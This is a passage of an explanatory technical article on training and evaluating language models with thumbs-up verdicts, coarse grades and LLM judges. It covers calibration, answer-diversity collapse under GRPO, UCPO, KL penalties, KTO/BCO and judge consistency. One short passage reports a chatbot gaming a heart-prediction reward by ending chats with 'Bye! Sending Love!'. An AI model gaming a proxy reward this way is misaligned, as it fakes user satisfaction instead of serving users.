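A single verdict is also a noisy target. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a model to estimate a team's chance of winning partway through an American football game. Rewarding it with a Brier score on the final result made its calibration worse and corrupted its written reasoning. They then scored it against the share of past games won from similar positions instead of the final result, and stopped the reward from changing the reasoning. With these changes, the model was as well calibrated as the betting market.

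Developers who have several people judge each answer could use the share who accept it in the same way. If each person independently accepts an answer with probability 0.7, using ten verdicts instead of one reduces the variance of the target from 0.21 to 0.021. The best report under a squared loss is still 0.7.

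## Learning to give any acceptable answer

Many training runs use the acceptability reward alone and never ask the model to state its confidence. A model trained this way still assigns a probability to every answer it could write, and a user can estimate these probabilities by asking the same question many times. However, the reward does not train these probabilities to measure the model's confidence.

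### Why the reward ignores the spread

Suppose a model describing the sled-dog photograph answers "husky" with probability 0.3, "dog" with probability 0.1 and "wolf" with probability 0.6. The annotator accepts "husky" and "dog" and rejects "wolf". If π(y) is the probability of answer y and R(y) is its reward, the expected reward is

Σ π(y) R(y) = Σ_{y accepted} π(y) = Z,

where Z is the total probability of the accepted answers, here 0.4. Moving any amount of probability from "husky" to "dog" takes that amount from one term of the sum and adds it to another, so Z stays the same. A model that says "husky" 40% of the time and never says "dog" earns 0.4 too, as does one that says each 20% of the time.

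Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) state in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that a model that is always right earns the maximum reward of 1, whether it repeats one accepted answer or spreads its probability over all of them. Similarly, the total-probability loss for candidate sets depends only on the candidates' combined probability, not on how it is divided among them. If "husky" and "dog" are both accepted, they earn the same reward, even though "husky" may be more useful because it is more specific and "dog" may be the answer most people would give.

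The indifference ends if annotators disagree, but the policy's output probabilities don't become more informative. If annotators accept "husky" with probability 0.9 and "dog" with probability 0.8, the best policy is to say "husky" every time. It gives "husky" probability 1 and "dog" probability 0, so its probabilities don't show how often annotators accept either answer.

### How one answer takes over

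The reward doesn't determine the spread, so the training procedure does. Lochab and colleagues analyse GRPO, the algorithm that RLCR also uses. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the average reward for its group of K answers, usually rescaled. Every accepted answer in the group has the same positive advantage, A⁺, and every rejected one has the same negative advantage.

With K = 8, the model in the example will on average produce "husky" 2.4 times, "dog" 0.8 times and "wolf" 4.8 times. The average reward is 0.4, so each accepted answer has an advantage of 0.6 before rescaling. Each copy of an answer adds its advantage to that answer's raw score, so the score of "husky" rises by 2.4 × 0.6 = 1.44 units and that of "dog" by only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The first increase is three times as large because the model already produced "husky" three times as often.

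For two accepted answers y₁ and y₂, the expected change in the logarithm of their probability ratio is

E[Δ log(π(y₁)/π(y₂))] = η A⁺ K (π(y₁) − π(y₂)),

where η is the step size. With η = 0.1, this comes to 0.1 × 0.6 × 8 × 0.2 = 0.096, so one step raises the ratio of "husky" to "dog" from 3 to about 3.3. Both answers become more likely at first, at the expense of "wolf". But the gap between them widens, which makes the next push more unequal still, and once little probability is left on "wolf", "husky" can only grow by taking probability from "dog".

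If the two answers start out equally likely, the formula predicts no change on average. But a group of eight usually contains more of one than the other, and the more common answer then has the advantage in the next round.

Lochab and colleagues checked this in a toy problem with 20 possible answers, three of them correct, where they could track every probability exactly. They trained for 300 steps from each of three starting points, using five random seeds for each. When the correct answers' starting probabilities were in the ratio 4:2:1 or 1.5:1.2:1, the one that started out most likely came to dominate the other two in every run. When they started out equally likely, one answer still came to dominate in every run, but which one depended on chance. One answer did so in three runs and the others in one run each. The model became very accurate in every case.

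An answer whose probability falls far enough is rarely sampled, so it has little chance to recover. At a probability of 0.01, "dog" would appear in only about 8% of groups of eight. Lochab and colleagues call the loss irreversible, which is slightly too strong, because a rare answer can still be sampled and reinforced. The concentration stops when all eight answers in each group are acceptable, because every reward then equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the group doesn't change the model. The final imbalance therefore depends on how far the most likely answer got ahead while the model was still making mistakes.

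Diversity is harder to measure in language models, because nobody can list all the correct solutions to a mathematics problem. Researchers usually report Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth epoch and the last, Pass@1 on two harder test sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

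These figures are only indirect evidence of concentration. If the correct solutions to a problem have total probability p, then Pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, however p is divided among them. The fall in Pass@256 means that correct solutions of every kind had become very rare on some problems. Concentration could cause this if the method that became dominant on the training problems doesn't work on the test problems. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. With no correct attempt to reinforce, training could only make wrong answers less likely, and Pass@256 on difficult tests rose above that of the original model.

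### Making the accepted answers equally likely

Lochab and colleagues propose a repair called UCPO, short for uniform-correct policy optimization. Let q be the model's probabilities for the accepted answers, rescaled to sum to one, and let u be the uniform distribution over the same answers. UCPO maximizes

log Z − τ KL(u ‖ q).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when q is uniform and grows without limit as the share of any accepted answer approaches zero. It is 0.14 when "husky" and "dog" have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and 1.61 when the shares are 0.99 and 0.01. For any positive τ, the only optimal policy never gives a rejected answer and gives every accepted answer equally often.

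In practice, developers can't list the accepted answers, so UCPO reweights the ones that appear in the group. It keeps the total push on accepted answers the same but shifts some of it to those with low probability. Suppose a group contains three copies of "husky" and one of "dog", and the model gives "husky" three times the probability of "dog". Ordinary training gives "husky" 75% of the push and "dog" 25%. With τ = 0.2, the value Lochab and colleagues used for language models, "husky" gets 70% and "dog" gets 30%.

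If each answer has its own independent raw score, as in the toy problem, this slows the growth of the lead by about a fifth but doesn't reverse it. The exact objective would begin to even out the answers' probabilities once Z passed 1 − τ, or 0.8. The reweighted version doesn't, because it multiplies the usual advantages, which shrink to zero as the model stops making mistakes. So the proof that the uniform policy is the only optimum doesn't show that training will reach it. Still, UCPO kept the three correct answers close to equally likely in the toy problem, and larger values of τ preserved more variety.

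The main tests used competition mathematics. The table shows Pass@64 on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a 2024 American competition. The entropy bonus, an earlier method, gives extra reward where the model was uncertain about what to write next.

| Model | Correctness only | Entropy bonus | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
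| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.3% | 60.0% | 56.7% |

Each problem counts for 3.3 percentage points, so UCPO's gains over correctness-only training on the three models amount to one, three and four problems. The entropy bonus matched or beat UCPO on two of the models. Averaged over five test sets, UCPO had the highest Pass@64 for every model, though it led the entropy bonus by only 0.2 points on one of them. Its average Pass@1 was close to correctness-only training's for the two larger models and two points lower for the smallest.

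Pass@64 measures variety only indirectly, as the formula above shows, though Lochab and colleagues use it for that purpose. They also measured variety directly, as the share of equations in a correct solution that appear in no other correct solution to the same problem. On AIME problems this share rose from 0.150 to 0.218, and its average over four groups of tests rose from 0.182 to 0.215.

A uniform spread also depends on what counts as one answer. If a model can express "dog" in nine wordings and "husky" in one, equal probability for each wording makes it say "dog" 90% of the time. The theory avoids this by counting all solutions that use the same strategy as one answer, but the formula for the weights uses the probability of each written response. Two long solutions can easily differ in probability by a factor of a million even if they use the same strategy, and the less likely one would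 then get almost all of the push that UCPO redistributes.

### Staying near the original model

The other common repair penalizes the trained model π for moving away from the original model a. Training maximizes the expected reward minus β KL(π ‖ a), where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines this objective when the reward is 1 or 0. The best policy is the original model with the probability of every accepted answer multiplied by e^(1/β), and all the probabilities then rescaled to sum to one.

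Every accepted answer gets the same multiplier, so the ratios between their probabilities don't change. In the example, "husky" stays three times as likely as "dog". With β = 0.5, the best probabilities are 0.62 for "husky", 0.21 for "dog" and 0.17 for "wolf". As β approaches zero, they approach 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which are the original model's probabilities given that the answer is acceptable. Dymetman calls this distribution the *filtered model*. It is the closest to the original of all models that never give a rejected answer.

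The right value of β depends on how often the original model gives acceptable answers. For the best policy to give acceptable answers 90% of the time, β must be about 0.23 if the original model does so 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it does so half the time.

Dymetman argues that this repair is fragile, because a real network may be unable to represent the filtered model. He illustrates the problem with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match, which leaves nine valid sequences out of 27. The model being trained chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it can't check whether the last matches the first. It can guarantee a match only by producing a narrower range of sequences. With β = 0.2, the best policy that training found put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The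 filtered model would have put about 49% on the six valid sequences that contain two different symbols.

Dymetman recommends swapping the two distributions in the divergence, so that training penalizes a model for neglecting any answer that the filtered model would give. In the toy problem, the best model by this measure kept far more variety, but only 39% of its sequences were valid, barely more than the original model's 35%. A limited model may therefore have to give up some variety to be more correct, whatever the objective. But the model's limits don't fully explain the collapse, because a version that could represent the filtered model still collapsed when β was small, unless he started from a model trained with a larger β.

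### What the output probabilities mean

| Training objective | "Husky" | "Dog" | "Wolf" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability reward alone | Anything from 0 to 1 | The rest | 0 |
| Uniformity penalty | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Weak penalty for leaving the original model | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *True acceptance probability* | *1* | *1* | *0* |

None of the three objectives can train a model to output the acceptance probabilities, because output probabilities must sum to one and the acceptance probabilities here sum to two. Under the uniformity penalty, an answer's probability depends on how many other answers are acceptable. A model that gives each of 20 acceptable answers 5% of the time is never wrong, but a user who reads the 5% as confidence will think the model is guessing.

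The penalty for diverging from the original model preserves some information in that model's preferences among acceptable answers, along with any bias in them. If the original model learned to imitate human writing, the ratio of 3 to 1 between "husky" and "dog" may reflect how often people use each word in this context, but it doesn't make "husky" three times as likely to be acceptable.

A uniform spread is no more truthful, though it may look more neutral. If Anna had marked "husky" and "wolf" as a candidate set, giving each a probability of one half would treat them as equally likely to be true, which she didn't say. If 80% of people would choose "husky" over "dog", an even split is also a poor forecast of their choices.

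Lochab and colleagues justify uniformity on other grounds. If one of three acceptable answers stops working after training, a uniform model is still right two thirds of the time, whichever answer fails, while a model that relies on one answer could be wrong every time. A small enough bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, leads close to the uniform policy, but not exactly to it as they state. The best policy under that objective always leaves some probability on rejected answers, about 4% in a problem with 20 answers, three of them correct, and a bonus weight of 0.2. Developers who want to know how likely an answer is to be acceptable need a separate report, such as the stated confidence in RLCR.

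### Likelihood training on examples

The methods described so far train the model using verdicts on its own answers. Supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes earlier in training, instead uses one acceptable answer to each question, written by a person. It maximizes the probability that the model gives to that answer.

In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) ask when correct demonstrations are enough to learn to give acceptable answers to new questions. If the demonstrator's habits belong to a small known family, maximizing likelihood works well. With 1,000 possible habits and 10,000 examples, their bound guarantees an error rate below 0.7% with 95% confidence. But this approach requires developers to model how particular people write, and two mathematicians who agree about which proofs are valid can still write very different ones. Joshi and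 colleagues prefer to assume only that the rule for what counts as acceptable belongs to a known collection.

Under this weaker assumption, maximizing likelihood can fail. Suppose each question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and the true rule either accepts only 0 or accepts both. If it accepts only 0, every training example will be 0, which is also consistent with the rule that accepts both. A model can therefore maximize the likelihood by answering 0 on the training questions and 1 on all others. If most test questions are new, it will be wrong on most of them. A model that always answers 0 has the same likelihood and is always right, so the result shows only that the objective allows this failure, not that a trained network would fail this way.

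Joshi and colleagues also consider limiting the model to one policy per rule, which spreads its probability evenly over the answers the rule accepts. This can fail even when the likelihood has a single maximum. Suppose the true rule accepts answers 1 to 11, a false rule accepts 1 and 12 to 20, and the demonstrator always writes 1. The true rule's policy gives answer 1 a probability of 1/11, but the false rule accepts only ten answers, so its policy gives answer 1 a probability of 1/10. The false rule therefore has the higher likelihood however many examples there are, and the resulting model is right only one time in ten.

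The logarithmic score is strictly proper, but that guarantee applies to forecasts of what the demonstrator will write. The best such forecast is answer 1 every time, which would have been acceptable. The restricted model can't express that forecast, and the closest policy it can express usually gives a wrong answer.

Their alternative gives every rule in the collection a weight of 1 and proceeds one question at a time:

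- The learner gives the answer that has the greatest total weight among the rules that accept it.
- When the demonstrator's answer arrives, the learner removes every rule that rejects it.
- It doubles the weight of every remaining rule that rejects the learner's own answer.

The total weight never increases, because the learner chose the answer with the most support and so removes at least as much weight as it adds by doubling. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, and that weight can't exceed the total, so a learner with N rules makes at most log₂ N mistakes. With 1,000 rules, it makes at most nine, while a simple majority vote among the rules consistent with the examples can make hundreds of mistakes. In the example with answers 0 and 1, both rules accept 0, so the learner always gives the right answer.

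The learner achieves this without finding out whether it was wrong. But its weights aren't probabilities that the rules are true, because a rule gains weight by disagreeing with the learner's answer. The method also has to keep a weight for every rule, which is impossible if the collection contains every setting of a large network's parameters.

### When no rule is exactly right

A single example can be hard to learn from even if there are only two rules. In *Partial Feedback Online Learning*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) consider rules that always give the same answer, such as "always 0" and "always 1". If the learner sees that 0 is acceptable, it can't rule out "always 1", because 1 may be acceptable too. It can only rule out that "always 1" is the only rule producing acceptable answers.

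Shao and colleagues therefore keep track of groups of rules. If the acceptable answers are always those given by some fixed group of rules, a learner with n rules can limit its mistakes to a number that doesn't depend on the number of questions. Their simplest bound grows exponentially with n, reaching 637 for ten rules. If no fixed group always matches the acceptable answers, the number of extra mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of questions, even with two rules.

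The earlier comparison of feedback by Pour and colleagues also allows every rule to be wrong sometimes, and it gives more exact rates. A learner's *regret* is how far it falls short of the best rule over T questions. In the table, k is the number of possible answers, and d is the most mistakes an opponent could force on the best deterministic learner, with that kind of feedback, if one of the rules were exactly right.

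| Feedback after each question | Regret |
|---|---|
| One acceptable answer | Can grow in proportion to T |
| One acceptable answer and a verdict on the learner's answer | At most of order √(d k T log T) |
| The full set | At most of order √(d T log T), and constant for some collections |

A case that Hanneke and colleagues adapted from this work shows how regret can grow in proportion to T. One question has three possible answers, and three rules accept {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} respectively. Suppose the acceptable set is {1, 2} two thirds of the time and {3} otherwise, and the demonstrator picks from it uniformly at random. Each answer then appears a third of the time. The examples would look the same if the two sets were instead {1, 3} and {2}, or {2, 3} and {1}.

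The best rule in each situation is wrong a third of the time. A learner that can't tell the situations apart might always answer 1, which is wrong a third of the time in two of them and two thirds of the time in the other. Its average error across the three situations is 4/9, and no other strategy has a lower average. In at least one of them, the learner will therefore make T/9 more mistakes than the best rule, on average. A learner that saw verdicts could try all three answers and find which one annotators accept least often.

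If one of the three rules were exactly right, examples would be almost as good as full sets here, because the learner could repeat the first answer it saw and make at most one mistake. Hanneke and colleagues show that with full sets, or with verdicts and a finite list of possible answers, any collection of rules that is learnable when one rule is exactly right is also learnable when none is. With examples, some collections are learnable only when one rule is exactly right.

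### A demonstrator who never shows answer 1

Learning from examples can also fail when one rule is exactly right. In a theorem published in November 2026, Hanneke and colleagues establish which collections of rules can be learned from examples, assuming that the questions are a random sample and that each has at most ℓ acceptable answers.

Their simplest hard case has three answers. Under all but one of the rules, answer 1 is acceptable for every question, along with either 2 or 3, with no pattern to which. Under the other rule, 2 and 3 are always acceptable and 1 never is. The learner can find out whether 1 is acceptable from the full set of acceptable answers to one question, or from a single verdict on answer 1. After that, it can give the same answer to every question and always be right.

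Now suppose the learner sees only examples, and they are a patternless series of 2s and 3s. Either 1 is always acceptable, along with whichever number the demonstrator showed, or 2 and 3 are both always acceptable and the demonstrator tosses a coin to choose between them. On a new question, answering 1 is always right in the first case and always wrong in the second. Answering 2 or 3 is right half the time in the first case and always right in the second. The learner minimizes its worst-case error rate by answering 1 a third of the time, which gives an error rate of one third on new questions in either case. More examples don't help as long as most questions are new.

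The general theorem is that a collection is learnable from examples exactly when the intersections of its rules are learnable from full sets. An intersection of several rules accepts only the answers that all of them accept. If a demonstrator shows only such answers, the examples are consistent with all the rules, so a successful learner must find answers that satisfy them all. In the hard case, intersecting a rule that accepts 1 with the rule that rejects it leaves only the 2 or 3, which follows no pattern and so can't be predicted for a new question. Checking intersections of up to ℓ + 1 rules is enough, because if sets of at most ℓ answers have no answer in common, some ℓ + 1 or fewer of those sets have none in common.

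Even when examples are enough, the learner may need far more examples than full sets. To reach an error rate of ε, it needs on the order of 1/ε full sets, ignoring logarithmic factors and the complexity of the collection. With examples, the upper bound is of order 1/ε^ℓ, and Hanneke and colleagues construct collections that need that many. With up to three acceptable answers per question (ℓ = 3), halving the error rate can take eight times as many examples but only about twice as many full sets. This is a worst case, and some equally complex collections need only about 1/ε examples.

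For tasks like writing proofs, where a question may have millions of acceptable answers, an exponent of ℓ would make the guarantee useless. The number of examples that Joshi and colleagues' method needs doesn't depend on the number of acceptable answers. It is proportional to (log N)/ε for a collection of N rules. The two results are compatible because the collections that require 1/ε^ℓ examples are infinite, so log N gives no bound for them. Which result is the better guide depends on how much the developers already know about what makes an answer acceptable.

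Verdicts avoid the worst of these problems, but only if the learner tests the right answers. Hanneke and colleagues' learner proposes answers uniformly at random during training, which adds a factor of k to their bound because it tests each answer only once in k tries, on average. A language model trained with an acceptability reward instead gets verdicts on the answers it already tends to give. If fine-tuning on the demonstrator's examples has left it never writing 1, it may go through a long training run without getting a verdict on 1, even though 1 was always acceptable.

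## Coarse ratings

A thumbs-up shows that an answer was good enough for the annotator, but not how good it was. Suppose quality is a number from 0 to 10 and Carla accepts anything worth at least 5. Her thumbs-up for "husky" then means its quality lies between 5 and 10, and a thumbs-down would have meant it lies below 5. Star grades divide the scale into more ranges, separated by *cut-offs*. A tie between two answers means the rater noticed no difference, so the difference in quality lies in a range around zero. All these marks give a range for an unseen number, as the record of a patient who leaves a study early gives a range for the time of death.

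### Scoring a forecast of the grade

Developers can score a forecast of the grade directly, as with other marks, but the Brier and logarithmic scores ignore the order of the grades. Suppose the grades are low, medium and high, and an answer gets "high". A forecast split evenly between medium and high has the same loss under either score as one split evenly between low and high, although medium is closer to the actual grade.

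The *ranked probability score* takes the order into account by using cumulative probabilities. If there are r grades, P_i is the forecast probability of grade i or lower, and E_i is 1 if the actual grade is i or lower and 0 otherwise, the loss is

Σ (P_i − E_i)², summed over i = 1 to r − 1.

*Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) also divides the sum by r − 1, but this doesn't change which forecast is best. Without this division, when the grade is "high", the forecast split between medium and high has a loss of 0² + 0.5² = 0.25, and the one split between low and high has 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

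Now suppose the true probabilities of low, medium and high are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

| Forecast (low, medium, high) | Loss if low | Loss if medium | Loss if high | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

Each term in the sum is the Brier score for a yes-or-no question about one cut-off. The expected loss is therefore 0.41 + (P₁ − 0.2)² + (P₂ − 0.5)², which is lowest only for the honest forecast. With two grades there is only one cut-off, so the score is the ordinary Brier score, as *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) notes.

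Researchers disagree about whether to prefer the ranked probability score. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) recommends it over the Brier and logarithmic scores for grading medical images. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) argues against it, noting that different proper scores often rank two imperfect forecasts differently. For example, if the third outcome occurs, (0.20, 0.45, 0.35) does better than (0.32, 0.30, 0.38) under the ranked probability score but worse under the Brier score. A model that can express the true probabilities does best by reporting them under either score, so the choice matters mainly for models that can't.

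### What the grades leave open

An honest forecast of an answer's grades doesn't determine its mean quality. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 10, with "low" covering values below 4, "medium" from 4 to just below 7, and "high" from 7 up. One answer is worth 3, 6 or 10 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, for a mean of 7.4. Another is worth 0, 4 or 7 with the same probabilities, for a mean of 4.7. The two answers have the same probability of receiving each grade, so the grades can't distinguish them. With these grade probabilities, the mean could be anything from 4.7 to just under 7.9.

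More cut-offs narrow this range. Some raters might accept answers that score 3 or higher, while others accept only those that score 8 or higher. If the developers know which raters use which cut-off, they can use the two groups' verdicts to work out the probability of reaching each level. Without that knowledge, any finer estimate depends on an assumption about how quality varies within each range.

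### How the cut-off changes the best answer

Suppose one answer is always worth 6. Another is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so its mean value is 9. If raters give a thumbs-up to any answer worth at least 5, they accept the first answer every time and the second 90% of the time. The acceptability reward is therefore higher for the first answer, even though its mean value is lower.

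| Answer | Mean quality | Accepted from 5 | Accepted from 7 | Accepted from a random level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 6 | 6 | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 with probability 0.9, otherwise 0 | 9 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

This preference is sensible if any answer below 5 does serious harm, but not if the developers want the highest average quality. They could train for average quality by drawing a level at random between 0 and 10 for each verdict and asking the rater whether the answer's quality is at least that high. An answer of quality 6 then gets a "yes" 60% of the time, so the average reward is the mean quality divided by ten. The method works only if raters can judge an answer against a stated level.

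A strict cut-off favors answers with a small chance of a top grade over answers that are reliably good. To test a training method, *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) converted helpfulness grades into verdicts by counting 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, an answer that always gets 4 scores 0. One that gets 5 a fifth of the time and 1 otherwise averages 0.2, although its mean grade is only 1.8.

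### Averaging grades

Developers often number the grades and average them, which treats the steps between grades as equal. With grades of 1, 2 and 3, an answer that always gets "medium" and one that gets "low" and "high" equally often both average 2. But if the typical quality of low, medium and high answers is 1, 6 and 8, the steady answer is better, with a mean quality of 6 against 4.5. If it is 3, 4 and 10, the mixed answer is better, with 6.5 against 4. The ranked probability score rewards honest forecasts using only the order of the grades, so the spacing matters only when developers use the forecast to choose between answers. Even then, the spacing can't reverse the choice if one answer is at least as likely as the other to get each grade or higher.

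Averaging across raters also assumes that they put the cut-offs in the same places. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, drops this assumption when combining grades from several language-model judges. His method uses a model from educational testing, in which the probability that a judge gives grade k or higher is

σ(αθ − β_k), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the answer's unseen quality, α measures how strongly the judge's grades depend on quality, and the β_k are that judge's cut-offs. For an answer with θ = 0 and judges with α = 1, a lenient judge whose top cut-off is −1 gives the top grade 73% of the time, while a strict judge whose top cut-off is 1 gives it 27% of the time.

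The method estimates all these numbers from the grades alone, alternating between the answers' qualities and the judges' parameters. On three benchmarks, its scores correlated more closely with human ratings than those of the other score-averaging methods Ahn tested. The method assumes that quality follows a bell curve. It also assumes that the judges' errors are independent, so if every judge favors long answers, it will count length as quality. It measures quality only relative to the average answer, so an answer with an estimate of 1 is one standard deviation above average but could still be bad.

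### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, trained language models on single verdicts. Their method starts with an implied reward, r, which is the logarithm of the answer's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under a frozen copy of the original model. It then subtracts a reference point, z, which in practice is the average implied reward of other answers in the same batch, or zero if that average is negative. The result goes through the logistic function:

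s = σ(β(r − z)),

where β is a setting. In the version given by *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), which applies the method to a newer type of language model, the loss is 1 − s after a thumbs-up and s after a thumbs-down, each multiplied by a weight that the developers choose. If the model has become twice as likely to give an answer, r is 0.69. With z = 0.2 and β = 1, s is 0.62, so the loss is 0.38 after a thumbs-up and 0.62 after a thumbs-down.

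The number s lies between 0 and 1, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the probability that raters accept an answer. With equal weights and a fixed reference point, the loss is the absolute difference between s and the verdict, which is an improper scoring rule. It pushes s towards 1 for answers that raters accept more than half the time and towards 0 for answers they accept less often. Training with this loss can still produce a better model. In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, a standard method that learns from pairs of answers.

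Jung and colleagues replace the absolute difference with the logarithmic score, so their method, BCO, trains a classifier whose output is σ(r − δ), where r now includes the factor β. The reference point δ is halfway between the average rewards of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down answers. They prove that the BCO loss is always larger than the DPO loss, so reducing it also limits the DPO loss.

Although the logarithmic score is strictly proper, this output isn't an acceptance probability either. Suppose raters accept each of the two answers to one question 90% of the time, and each of the two answers to another question 10% of the time. The original model gives every answer a probability of one half. An honest classifier would give both answers to a question the same output, so they would need the same implied reward r. But their probabilities must still sum to one, so neither can change, and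 r must be zero for all four answers. With a shared δ, the output is therefore the same for answers with acceptance probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

BCO also reweights the thumbs-down examples so that each kind of prompt is as common among them as among the thumbs-up examples. Without this, a model that writes well but codes badly would learn mostly from praise for its writing and complaints about its code. But the reweighting also removes information about which prompts tend to get acceptable answers. The implied reward can therefore help compare two answers to the same prompt, but it can't be used to tell whether either is likely to be acceptable.

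Later methods mostly change what counts as a rating. *ToolRec* (2026) applies a weighted version of KTO to suggestions that users of a phone assistant click or ignore, and reduces the weight of an ignored suggestion unless other signals also count against it. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* treats one user's writing as thumbs-up examples and other people's writing as imperfect thumbs-down examples. Much of the other people's writing would suit the user too, so the method subtracts an estimate of this overlap from the loss on their texts. As with other losses that use negative weights, this estimate can fall below zero, and the method then replaces it with zero.

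Developers who want a probability can train a separate classifier on the verdicts. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one with cross-entropy to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would add a heart to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, so they raised the share to 10% in the training data. If they sampled the messages at random within each group, an output of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a real probability of about 0.9%. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average output had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often users added hearts. This supports using the classifier to compare versions, but it doesn't show that the outputs are calibrated, because the correlation would be the same if every output were a hundred times too high.

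Using the classifier as part of the reward increased hearts by up to 28%. When the classifier had too much weight in the reward, the chatbot began ending conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

### Ties and unstable grades from automated judges

Language models now give many of the grades that developers use. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 models grade responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each. Even the most consistent models gave their most common grade only 70 to 80% of the time, and some others only 40 to 50%. The grades also bunched near the top of the scale. Two of the strongest judges gave average grades between 7 and 8 out of 10 to responses that GPT-4 had rejected in favor of another. Girrbach and colleagues call this poor calibration, though they are describing grades, not stated probabilities.

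Bunching produces ties. The next table, calculated from their results, shows how often judges gave the same grade to the response GPT-4 preferred and the one it rejected, and how often they would agree with GPT-4 if a coin toss broke each tie.

| Judge | Ties, 5 points | Ties, 10 points | Agreement, 5 points | Agreement, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5% | 27.1% | 71.4% | 74.8% |
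| Phi-4 14B | 62.2% | 39.7% | 60.5% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 51.8% | 44.2% | 61.6% | 61.0% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 69.0% | 33.8% | 51.4% | 51.2% |

The ten-point scale reduced ties for every judge but improved agreement for only two of these four. InternLM2.5 had half as many ties, but its extra distinctions were no better than guesses.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, compared judges' grades with the same judges' choices between two responses. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the two conflicted for 23.3% of pairs on a five-point scale. This count includes pairs where the judge gave equal grades but preferred one response, as should happen with coarse grades when both qualities fall in the same range. They also count it as a contradiction if a judge finds A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C. A judge who notices only differences of at least 1 point would do this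 with qualities of 6.2, 5.6 and 5.0. Most of the contradictions among choices involved ties, so the totals overstate how irrational the judges were.

### Finer scales and probability-weighted grades

A judge assigns a probability to each possible grade before writing one. Developers can use these probabilities to compute an average grade instead of taking the most likely one. If a judge gives one response a 60% chance of 4 and a 40% chance of 5, and another a 60% chance of 4 and a 40% chance of 3, the most likely grade is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6.

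*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that a judge's probability-weighted average grade identified the better response more often than its likeliest grade did in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o's likeliest grades tied on a nine-point scale, the average was higher for the better response 72% of the time. Moving to a 99-point scale raised the share of pairs with tied likeliest grades from 17% to 20%. Asking judges to reason before grading concentrated their probabilities on fewer grades and often made the average less accurate. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on one benchmark was 72.7% with reasoning and 79.3% without it.

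In the tests by Girrbach and colleagues, weighting grades by their probability raised average accuracy on pairs from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B but lowered it from 74% to 64% for Qwen3 14B. A judge's grade probabilities are predictions of its own next word, so they may not match how often people give each grade. To make them forecast human grades, developers would have to train the judge on those grades with a proper scoring rule.

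Wang, Song and colleagues tested whether the two remedies reduce conflicts between grades and choices. For Llama 3.1 70B, the conflict rate fell from 23.3% to 17.1% with probability weighting, to 17.9% with a 100-point scale, and to 14.9% with both. However, their printed formula applies the softmax to probabilities that are already normalized. Taken literally, it would give a response 3.5 on a five-point scale when the judge is certain it deserves 5. Such scores may still rank responses well, but they aren't average grades. *JudgeMoE* (2026) keeps more of the information by combining several judges' full sets of grade probabilities before computing one average.

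The range of a rating scale can matter as much as how fine it is. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 people and six models grade the same 150 items on three scales. Agreement between people and models (1 is perfect) was 0.853 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. Raters could use fractions on all three, so the differences came from the range and not from coarseness.

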